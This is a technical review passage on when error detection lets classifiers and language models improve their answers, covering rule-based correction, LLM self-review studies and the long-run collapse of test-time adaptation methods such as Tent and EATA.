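Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly. Its error detector flags 140 of the 200 errors, but also 80 of the correct answers. For each flagged picture, the system switches to the class with the second-highest probability. If that class is right for 40% of the flagged errors, the system corrects 56 errors. It also makes the 80 flagged correct answers wrong, because each picture has only one true class.

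| Response to the 220 flags | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on answered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Replace the answers | 776 | 224 | 0 | 77.6% |
| Abstain | 720 | 60 | 220 | 92.3% |

Let F be the number of flagged answers, p the detector's precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and ρ the repair rate (the share of flagged errors for which the new answer is right). The system repairs F · p · ρ answers and breaks F · (1 − p), so replacement produces a net gain only if

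p · ρ > 1 − p

The new answers for the flagged pictures must be right more often than the old ones. The precision here is 140/220, or 0.64, so the repair rate would have to exceed 0.57. At a precision of 0.80, a repair rate above 0.25 is enough, and at 0.90, a rate above 0.11 is enough. At 0.50 or below, no repair rate produces a gain.

This condition does not include the share of all errors that the detector finds. A stricter threshold might flag only 60 errors and 10 correct answers. At the same repair rate, the system would repair 24 answers and break 10, a net gain of 14, although the detector would find 30% of the errors instead of 70%.

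Abstention needs much less precision than replacement. It raises accuracy on the remaining answers whenever p exceeds the classifier's overall error rate, which is 20% here. With a repair rate of 40%, replacement needs a precision above 71%. The example detector's precision is between these values, so it helps a system that abstains and harms one that replaces answers.

Replacement becomes safer if the second attempt can return the original answer. If the system keeps a share k of the flagged right answers, the condition becomes

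p · ρ > (1 − p) · (1 − k)

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a probe on a language model's internal activations to flag arithmetic steps as wrong, then sent the model a message saying that the flagged step looked wrong. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the most effective wording, the model repaired 11.8% of the errors, or about 21. Models kept nearly all of the right steps; changing all 22 would have slightly outweighed the repairs. With one strongly worded message, the model repaired 16 errors and broke one right step.

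### Error detection and correction rules

Some researchers write detection and correction as separate logical rules, which engineers can read. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, developed such rules for classifiers that use GPS records to infer whether someone was walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. A detection rule for class i has the form

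error(x) ← pred_i(x) ∧ (cond_1(x) ∨ … ∨ cond_m(x))

It marks an answer as an error if the classifier predicted class i and at least one of the listed conditions holds. A correction rule for class j has the form

corr_j(x) ← (cond_1(x) ∧ pred_i(x)) ∨ …

A correction rule assigns class j if the classifier predicted class i and a particular condition holds. One rule can list several such pairs of predicted class and condition. The system first uses the detection rules to erase suspect answers, then applies the correction rules only to those answers.

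The conditions can come from domain knowledge or from other models. Xi and colleagues used a speed limit, taken from the highest speeds in the training data, and a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each kind of movement. An algorithm then used labelled examples to choose among the conditions. For each class, it kept adding the condition that caught the most errors, as long as the class's recall (the share of its true members that the classifier assigns to it) did not fall by more than a set amount.

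Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, worked out when such a rule helps. Let P be the precision of a class (the share of its predictions that are right) and R its recall. Let s be the share of its predictions for which the condition holds, and e the error rate among those predictions. Erasing them changes precision by

s / (1 − s) · (e − (1 − P))

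and lowers recall by

(1 − e) · s · R / P

Suppose a dataset contains 100 foxes, and a classifier answers "fox" 100 times and is right 80 times. A condition holds for 20 of these answers, and 12 of the 20 are wrong. Then precision P and recall R are both 0.80, s is 0.20 and e is 0.60. Erasing the 20 answers raises precision by 0.10, because 72 of the remaining 80 are right, and lowers recall by 0.08. Precision rises exactly when e is greater than 1 − P. As with useful abstention, the condition has to pick out answers that are wrong more often than usual, here for a single class.

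Relabelling is harder. Shakarian and colleagues prove that moving the erased answers to another class can raise that class's precision only if they are right more often than the classifier's usual answers for that class. Relabelling can therefore increase overall accuracy while lowering the class's precision. If 9 of the 20 suspect "fox" pictures show dogs and 8 show foxes, relabelling them all as "dog" gives a net gain of one right answer. But only 45% of the new "dog" answers are right, so the precision of that class falls if the classifier's "dog" answers are usually 80% right.

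They also note that, in their experience with these rules, detecting errors often seems easier than correcting them. They explain that a condition can pick out doubtful "fox" answers even when "fox" is still the most likely class, so improving those answers takes a further condition that tells the pictures apart.

Contradictions between labels are promising conditions because they should keep working under distribution shift. If a model labels a car both "Toyota" and "US brand", at least one label is wrong wherever the picture came from. The contradiction doesn't show which one, so the system still has to decide what to change.

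### Results with trajectories and vision transformers

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), one that combined convolutional and recurrent layers (LRCN), and one that added attention to that combined design (LRCNa).

| Network | Precision of error detection | Share of errors found | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
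| CNN | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| LRCN | 0.996 | 0.780 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| LRCNa | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.751 | 0.763 |

The CNN had the best overall detection score, but correction did not improve its accuracy. For LRCN, the detection scores imply that the rules find about 197 of the 253 errors in every 1,000 trajectories, with about one false alarm, yet correction raised accuracy by only 13 in 1,000. Part of the gap between detection and correction may be an artefact, because Xi and colleagues don't state whether they measured detection on training or test data, and rules usually perform better on the data used to choose them.

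They also removed walking and driving from the training data, so the classifiers had no class for some of the movements in the test data. Rules learned from the same reduced data could not assign the missing classes either, but they still improved accuracy by 6% to 9% by detecting errors. When the rule learner also received 20% of the samples from the missing classes, with their labels, accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%.

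*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) applied detection rules to vision transformers that give each picture a broad class, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". The algorithm learned from labelled examples which pairs of classes do not belong together. It could also use the outputs of a second model and of yes-or-no classifiers.

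The table gives the F1 score for error detection (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and accuracy on the specific classes before and after retraining.

| Data and model | F1 for detecting errors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles, ViT-B/16 | 0.83 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, DINOv2 | 0.78 | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| 36 OpenImages classes, ViT-B/16 | 0.66 | 57.7% | 60.1% |

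The last F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every OpenImages picture would already score about 0.6. Contradictions alone also explain little of the error detection on military vehicles. The model gave the wrong specific class to about 740 of the 1,621 test pictures, but its two labels contradicted each other on only 126, so most of the signal must have come from the other models.

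The accuracy gains came from retraining the classifiers, not from replacing their answers during use. Kricheli and colleagues turned the learned rules into constraints and retrained the classifiers on labelled pictures, with a penalty for violating the constraints. Their results support error detection in vision transformers and show that knowledge about errors can improve training, but not that a deployed transformer can correct its own answers.

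### First-order and second-order confidence

Language models allow a more direct test, because a user can ask them to review their answers. It is puzzling that such a review could work. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable next token, or piece of text. If its confidence comes only from those probabilities, the answer it gave is already its highest-rated one, and the model has no basis for rejecting it.

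Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, propose a solution from research on human decision-making. In a first-order system, a single signal selects the answer and determines the confidence in it. In a second-order system, a partly independent signal evaluates the finished answer, so the evaluation can disagree with the choice. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

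The test of this idea used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 7,227 trivia questions. The model first gave a short answer and chose one of ten confidence levels. It then received the question and its own answer again and judged whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received that verdict too and answered the question a second time. All steps used greedy decoding, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

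Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 540 of its 1,764 wrong ones, which implies about 110 false alarms and a precision of about 83%. Replacing the rejected answers would therefore raise accuracy if it corrected more than about 20% of the wrong ones among them. When the model revised a wrong answer, it found the right one about a third of the time, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. This gain and the accompanying significance test imply that the second answers corrected about 310 errors and replaced about 40 right answers with wrong ones.

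Among the model's wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48) at predicting which ones it would reject when asked to verify them. The confidence it had stated earlier did better (0.74), and a probe on its internal activations at the line break just after the answer reached 0.96. A language model processes text in order, so these activations formed before it reached the request to verify the answer.

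When Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the answer's input vectors with averages, the model almost lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its d′, a standard measure of sensitivity where 0 means no ability, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought d′ back to 0.89. Removing only those activations from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

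This is the best available reply to Huang and colleagues' question of why a model that can recognise an error would make it in the first place. Producing an answer and evaluating a finished one are partly different computations, and the evaluation can use knowledge that did not determine the answer. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern.

The evidence for self-correction is weaker than the evidence for a separate evaluation. Most of the high AUROCs measure how well a signal predicts the model's own verdict, which can be wrong. Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities did so with an AUROC of 0.76. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe of its internal signal predicted which corrections succeeded with an AUROC of only 0.61, while the observable signals together did no better than chance.

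The design also favoured the second answer. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the last one did not, and the second answers often contained it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model reason before it answered. A fair comparison would allow reasoning in the first answer too.

A test on classifying how two sentences relate shows why a model should not act on every rejection. On 3,395 "neutral" cases, Gemma rejected about 910 right answers and about 910 wrong ones, a precision of 50%. Replacing all of them could not have raised accuracy. But Gemma kept many of the answers it had rejected, and accuracy rose from 59.4% to 66.1%.

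### Why reviews often make answers worse

Earlier studies mostly found that language models lose accuracy when they review their reasoning without outside help. Huang and colleagues asked four models to check their own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and answer again.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
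| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions, so small differences between them may be due to chance. But the direction is consistent, and GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

A system that reviews every answer faces a version of the net-gain condition that becomes stricter as the model improves. If accuracy is a, the repair rate over all errors is ρ and the review breaks a share b of the right answers, accuracy rises only if

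(1 − a) · ρ > a · b

If a model with 95.5% accuracy corrects 30% of its wrong answers, its overall accuracy still falls if it changes more than 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At 60% accuracy and the same repair rate, that threshold is 20%.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the negative results and reports improvements when models use unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from the output. Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero and the models' accuracy still fell. The wording of the prompt did affect the size of the drop. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one review when neutrally asked to verify the answer and explain the verdict, compared with a fall to 43.5% under a different prompt.

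Some reported gains from self-correction depend on a poor first attempt. An earlier study found that self-correction raised the score on a writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt and got 81.8 without any correction. Having the model review those better answers then lowered the score to 75.1. Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for gains from self-correction. When three copies of a model debated mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

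The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* requires a fair test of self-correction to start from the best first answer the system could have given with the same resources. Among studies up to May 2024, it found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables self-correction in general tasks. It found exceptions for tasks whose responses split into parts that are easy to check separately, and for models trained extensively in correction.

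Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder grade-school mathematics problems. Each model first judged whether its wrong solutions were correct. In a separate test, it was asked to check and correct the same solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) |
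| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

GPT-3.5 recognised eight times as large a share of its errors as Claude 3 Haiku but corrected no more of them. Claude could correct errors it had not detected because the second request led it to solve the problem again. Solving a problem again may fix a wrong solution, but it may also spoil a right one, and Li tested only wrong ones. GPT-3.5's 45 repairs would be cancelled out if it also broke 45 of its 332 right solutions (14%), and DeepSeek-Chat's five repairs would be cancelled out if it broke five of its 470 (about 1%).

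Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The idea is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the confidence intervals for the three correction rates overlap. The models also classified their own errors, so the finding that stronger models make deeper errors depends on the same kind of self-assessment that is being studied.

A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output but caught the same errors when they came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after an error helped them correct it. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers from another source. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because Gemma's own errors came from questions it had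 failed, while the outside answers covered many questions it could answer correctly.

Training can make correction more reliable. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. All of them sometimes recovered, but the success rates of all but R1, a reasoning model, fell by an average of 62 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the internal evaluation signal while they work, but they did not test this.

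These experiments used models now well behind the best, so the detection and correction rates are poor estimates for the strongest models of late 2026, although the conditions for a net gain still apply. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), an October case study of six frontier models, still describes self-correction without external feedback as limited. It also found that a model's explanation of an error may not match its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. A convincing explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that the model has corrected it.

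### What an external check adds

An external check provides evidence about an answer from a source other than the model that produced it. It can improve every part of the net-gain condition. A failed test is good evidence that a program has an error, which raises precision. The error message may show what to change, which raises the repair rate. The model can leave a program that passes unchanged, which makes it less likely to break a correct answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that self-correction works well in tasks with reliable external feedback, such as that from code interpreters.

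Researchers can use true labels to estimate how much a perfect error check could help. When Huang and colleagues used them to decide which answers GPT-4 should revise, its mathematics accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, whereas one review without labels had lowered it to 91.5%. With the same help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on common-sense questions. But each question had five options, so guessing at random among those not yet ruled out would have corrected half the errors within two rounds and raised accuracy to about 88%. Most of GPT-3.5's improvement could therefore have come from the labels rather than from any ability to correct its reasoning.

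Checks differ in how far they narrow down the answer. A speed of 90 kilometres an hour rules out walking but doesn't separate a car from a bus or a train, so the system still depends on the model for a replacement answer. A barcode can identify the part in a photograph directly, in which case the system may not need the model's answer at all.

One model can serve as a check on another if the two make different errors. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, combined six object detectors, each trained on simulated aerial pictures in different weather. Their method used learned rules to discard suspect detections, then accepted as many of the remaining labels as possible while limiting conflicting labels for the same object. Across 15 test sets with mixed weather, its F1 score was on average 13.6% higher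 than the best single detector's.

A later version, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), combined six detectors based on vision transformers. Its rules flagged errors using each detection's distance from typical examples in the detector's own feature space. They found 19% of the errors with a precision of 74%. The combined system had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best single detector, but a simple majority vote also reached 0.64. On ordinary images, then, the improvement came from having six models, not from the rules. The researchers also used the true labels to remove detections that matched no real object, which a deployed system could not do.

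The same study paired a detector for colour pictures with one for infrared pictures, trained on matching scenes. Their answers almost never conflicted, and the combination scored 0.67, slightly below the infrared detector's 0.68. Comparing two models' answers cannot expose an error that both models make, and no method that chooses among existing answers can find the right class if none of the models proposed it.

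Many deployed systems have no suitable check. A wildlife camera may take one photograph of an animal that never returns. An X-ray program may report a scan as normal, and no one orders the further test that would show otherwise. Open-ended writing may have no test that separates a good answer from a bad one. A system can still abstain in such cases if its confidence score is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. To replace its answer, though, it has to rely on whatever its own second attempt adds to the first.

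## Updating a classifier on its own predictions

A system that updates itself well could keep improving with use, as the third premise of autonomous correction requires. Researchers call updating a model without labels test-time adaptation (TTA). A trained model receives a stream of unlabelled images, usually in batches. It classifies each batch and adjusts itself before the next arrives.

### Adapting without labels

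The simplest kind of TTA does not use the model's answers at all. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring each feature to a standard scale. If x is the value of a feature, the layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ · x̄ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. After training, the layer normally keeps the μ and σ of the training pictures. In fog, the features have a different average and spread, so the old values no longer standardise them. The system can recompute μ and σ from the current batch instead. Every batch gets fresh values, so one odd batch does no lasting damage.

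Entropy minimisation goes further. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, recomputed μ and σ and then also adjusted γ and β to make the model's predictions more certain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each batch, Tent takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy, and the new γ and β apply from the next batch on. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The method rests on an observation that matches the premise of a usable signal: predictions with lower entropy are more often right.

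Another option is pseudo-labelling, in which the system treats its own prediction as the true label and trains on it in the usual way, often only when the confidence passes a threshold. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes pseudo-labelling as widely used alongside entropy minimisation. Teacher-student schemes refine the idea with two copies of the model. The student trains on targets from the teacher, and the teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's.

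Some methods also select which pictures to learn from. EATA skips pictures whose predictions have high entropy or resemble earlier ones, and it penalises moving the weights far from their original values. ETA is the same method without the penalty.

Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and spread within each picture, so they have no stored statistics to refresh. This rules out the safest kind of adaptation, but riskier kinds remain possible, such as using entropy minimisation to adjust the model's scales and shifts.

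### One step of entropy minimisation

Take a classifier with two classes, fox and dog, and let z be the logit for fox minus the logit for dog. The probability of fox is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the entropy is

H = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

Differentiating H with respect to p gives ln((1 − p) / p), which equals −z. Differentiating p with respect to z gives p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

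Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size η changes z to

z + η · z · p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the change has the same sign as z. The update therefore moves whichever class is ahead, fox or dog, further ahead, and the formula does not include the true class.

If z = 1, the classifier answers "fox" with 73% confidence. Then p(1 − p) is 0.197, so a step of size 1 raises z to 1.197 and the confidence to 77%. The table compares this with a step of the same size on a pseudo-label and on a true label.

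| The step lowers | New z | New probability of fox |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.20 | 77% |
| The loss on the pseudo-label "fox" | 1.27 | 78% |
| The loss on the true label, if it is "fox" | 1.27 | 78% |
| The loss on the true label, if it is "dog" | 0.27 | 57% |

When the classifier's prediction is right, the two unsupervised steps move it in the same direction as a step on the true label. When the prediction is wrong, they move it further from the correct answer, while the labeled step moves it closer.

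The entropy step is largest when the classifier is about 82% confident. It is small near 50%, and at 99% it is a fifth of its maximum size, so most of the learning comes from moderately confident answers. EATA skips uncertain pictures, which removes many errors from the training signal but leaves confident errors.

### How an update spreads to other pictures

A system cannot adjust z for one picture alone, because all pictures share the same weights. Suppose z is the product of a weight vector w and the picture's feature vector x. The entropy step on x changes w, and this changes the logit difference z′ of another picture x′ by

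η · z · p(1 − p) · (x · x′)

The last factor is large when the two pictures have similar features. Suppose the first picture shows a dog that the classifier calls "fox" with z = 1, and its feature vector has length 1. The second picture also shows a dog, which the classifier barely gets right, with z′ = −0.10, or 52% for dog. If x · x′ is 0.8, one step on the first picture adds 0.16 to z′. This raises z′ to 0.06, so the classifier now calls the second picture "fox" too. From then on, entropy steps on the second picture also push it towards "fox".

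The same mechanism can correct errors. If both pictures had shown foxes, the step would have turned a narrowly wrong answer into a right one. The result depends on whether the classifier's moderately confident answers on similar pictures are mostly right. Scattered errors largely cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a breed of dog with a red coat, all shift the classifier in the same direction.

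Wang and colleagues knew that entropy alone is a risky objective, because a model can trivially minimize it for a single prediction by giving all the probability to the most likely class. They guard against this by lowering the entropy of a whole batch through shared parameters. But a batch also has a trivial solution, because a model that labels every picture "fox" with complete certainty has zero entropy.

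### Gains over short runs

Adaptation often helps a great deal in the short run. Wang and colleagues tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to small images. The table shows accuracy at the highest corruption severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 59.2% | 32.8% |
| Recomputed normalisation | 82.7% | 57.4% |
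| Pseudo-labels | 84.3% | 58.8% |
| Tent | 85.7% | 62.7% |

On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed normalisation and 47.4% for the best earlier method, which relied on special training. Tent needed no labels and only one gradient computation per image.

Most of the gain on the small pictures came from recomputing the normalisation, which involves no learning from predictions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found the same pattern with a stronger network. Over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the normalisation raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. EATA's filter made the learning almost inactive, so its results differed from those of recomputing the normalisation by an average of 0.09 points.

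Adaptation helped most where the network was least accurate. Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest corruption severity, and from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest. Each method did worse than the unchanged network in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild corruptions, such as a slight change in brightness, on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. An operator with an accurate classifier and little distribution shift therefore has the least to gain from adaptation.

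Updating a classifier on its own predictions can make it less accurate if those predictions are poor to begin with. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and adapted it to photographs of house numbers, and its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. When they adapted a network from house numbers to handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0%.

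### Why short tests missed the collapse

In these experiments, a fresh copy of the model usually adapted to one kind of corruption at a time, but a deployed system doesn't start afresh whenever the weather changes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studies models that keep updating. It defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model left unchanged.

The standard long test at the time joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Tent's accuracy collapsed on it, but several newer methods seemed stable. Press and colleagues found three reasons to distrust that result. The stream was too short, so a method that was slowly losing accuracy could still be outperforming the unchanged model when the stream ended. The corruptions differed greatly in difficulty, which made accuracy fluctuate and hid any trend. They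 also changed abruptly, whereas real changes such as nightfall or dust building up on a lens are gradual.

Their own benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every picture. One fades out while the other fades in, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. To keep the difficulty constant, they ran an unchanged ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 463 million corrupted pictures and recorded its accuracy for every pair of corruptions at every pair of severities. They then chose routes from one corruption to the next that kept this accuracy close to a target: 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard. Harder pictures therefore don't explain a decline in an adapting model's accuracy on such a stream.

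Each run has 7.5 million pictures, or about 117,000 updates in batches of 64. A camera that classifies ten frames a second would process that many pictures in less than nine days.

### Results over 7.5 million pictures

The table gives the ResNet-50's average accuracy over nine runs at each difficulty. CoTTA is a teacher-student method that also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. The method in the last row resets all the adapted parameters at regular intervals.

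| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed normalisation | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium benchmark, the unchanged model classified 173 of 1,000 pictures correctly and Tent classified 14. Tent also recomputes the normalisation, which alone would have given 279 correct answers, so learning from its own predictions accounts for the loss of 265. CoTTA also collapsed, even though it includes a safeguard against collapse.

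ETA is the best example of a method that would have passed a short test. On the stream of 750,000 pictures, its accuracy averaged 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the unchanged model, and showed no sign of decline. But on the medium version of CCC, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

EATA was the only earlier learning method that did not collapse on the ResNet-50, but it collapsed on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On the medium benchmark, the unchanged transformer scored 42.0%, EATA 38.5% and periodic resets 50.2%. On the hard benchmark, they scored 22.0%, 8.6% and 23.8%. EATA had beaten the unchanged transformer on the shorter test, by 44.4% to 40.1%. When Press and colleagues doubled the penalty that holds EATA's weights near their original values, its accuracy on the medium benchmark fell from 38.5% to 16.5%.

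The difficulty of these benchmarks matters, since a model that is right 17% of the time has mostly wrong predictions to learn from. ETA collapsed on the medium and hard versions but not on the easy one. But models that start out right more than half the time can collapse too. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the highest-severity part of CIFAR-10-C 20 times. Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy, while the unchanged network scored 56.5%. On a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions, Tent reduced accuracy from 54.7% to 18.4%.

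The result on CIFAR-10-C contradicts an experiment by Press and colleagues, in which Tent did not collapse on this dataset after 100 million images. The learning rate may explain the difference, because long runs are very sensitive to it. In the study by Sójka and colleagues, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered CoTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 10.3%. An operator without labels cannot directly check which learning rate is safe.

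### From improvement to collapse

Press and colleagues built a small model to explain why adaptation can help at first and then do harm. Two groups of points in a plane represent two classes, and a classifier with one normalisation layer separates them. A shift then rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent adapts the classifier by changing how much weight each direction gets.

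With moderate noise, the classifier converges to the direction that separates the shifted classes. With strong noise, it reaches that direction but then moves past it. The noise spreads the points so widely that a classifier relying on the noise gets large logit differences, and therefore low entropy, for most of them. These confident predictions have little to do with the true class, so accuracy drops even though entropy, the training objective, keeps falling throughout.

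In the small model, the adapted weights also grow without limit. Press and colleagues observed this growth in a real ResNet-50, but it became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed. Weight growth therefore cannot serve as an early warning, and a penalty on large weights would act too late.

### Periodic resets

*RDumb* counters the loss of accuracy by restoring the model's original weights at fixed intervals. Between resets, the model adapts by the same rule as ETA. On corruptions that Press and colleagues had set aside for tuning, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting works because a model reset every 1,000 steps spends most of its time near its highest accuracy.

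The exact reset interval mattered little in this case. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. But Press and colleagues needed labelled images to learn this, and a good interval for one method can be very bad for another. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports results for fixed intervals in a more elaborate method. Average accuracy on CCC was 35.9% with a reset every 20,000 steps and 7.7% with one every 1,000.

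Resets limit how long damage can build up, but an update can still do harm between resets. For one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested, a Swin transformer, the model updated with periodic resets scored 8.0% on the hard benchmark, below the unchanged model's 9.3%.

### Averaged and frozen teachers

Teacher-student schemes were supposed to make adaptation stable. In the usual version, the teacher's weights after step n are

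teacher_n = β · teacher_(n−1) + (1 − β) · student_n

where β, here the averaging factor and not a shift, is typically 0.999. The teacher changes slowly, so a few bad updates to the student hardly affect the targets.

Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging only delays collapse. They split each change in the student's weights into a useful part, which true labels would also have produced, and an error caused by the teacher's wrong targets. The errors enter the student and, through the average, the teacher, which then gives worse targets that cause larger errors in the next update. They add that the original weights' share in the teacher's average, βⁿ, shrinks towards zero, but this matters less than it seems because the student also started from those weights. More exactly, the teacher follows the student's drift about 1,000 steps behind, which gives little protection over a run of 117,000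 updates.

Their remedy is to set β to 1, so the teacher never changes. Its targets are still often wrong, but they do not get worse as the student changes. The student can surpass the teacher because the two receive differently altered versions of the same picture. To isolate the effect, Sójka and colleagues reduced two methods to their learning objectives. The consistency objective trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, and the contrastive objective trains it to produce similar features for two versions of the same picture. The table shows the student's accuracy with a ResNet-50.

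| Method | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times over | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Recomputed normalisation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

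The choice of teacher makes little difference after one pass through ImageNet-C, but over longer streams it determines whether the model collapses. The second row gives context for the gains, because these students also recompute their normalisation. With the consistency objective and a frozen teacher, they did no better than normalisation alone. Only the contrastive objective improved on that.

Four complete methods gave similar results. Across 40 long tests, the versions with averaged teachers ended more than a percentage point below the unchanged model in 21 cases. The versions with frozen teachers did so in three, all with batches of ten pictures. But on CCC in batches of 64, all four frozen versions scored between 16.3% and 26.3%, compared with 27.3% for recomputed normalisation and 37.0% for periodic resets.

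A frozen teacher can also make a model perform worse. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, CoTTA with its averaged teacher had the best result of all the methods, 52.8%, and freezing the teacher made that result 17.4 points worse. On ImageNet-R, freezing it made the result 11.0 points worse. CoTTA's lead may not last, because the number of pictures that the original model got right and the updated one got wrong kept rising with each repetition. In another experiment, which repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times, a version of CoTTA with a very slowly updated teacher began well ahead of the frozen version and ended behind it.

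For vision transformers, the gains were modest. An unchanged ViT-B/16 scored 39.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream. With learning rates suited to the ordinary, shorter benchmark, all four methods with averaged teachers scored lower, between 33.9% and 38.4%. Freezing the teacher raised their scores to between 39.4% and 43.5%, so the best result was less than four points above the unchanged model.

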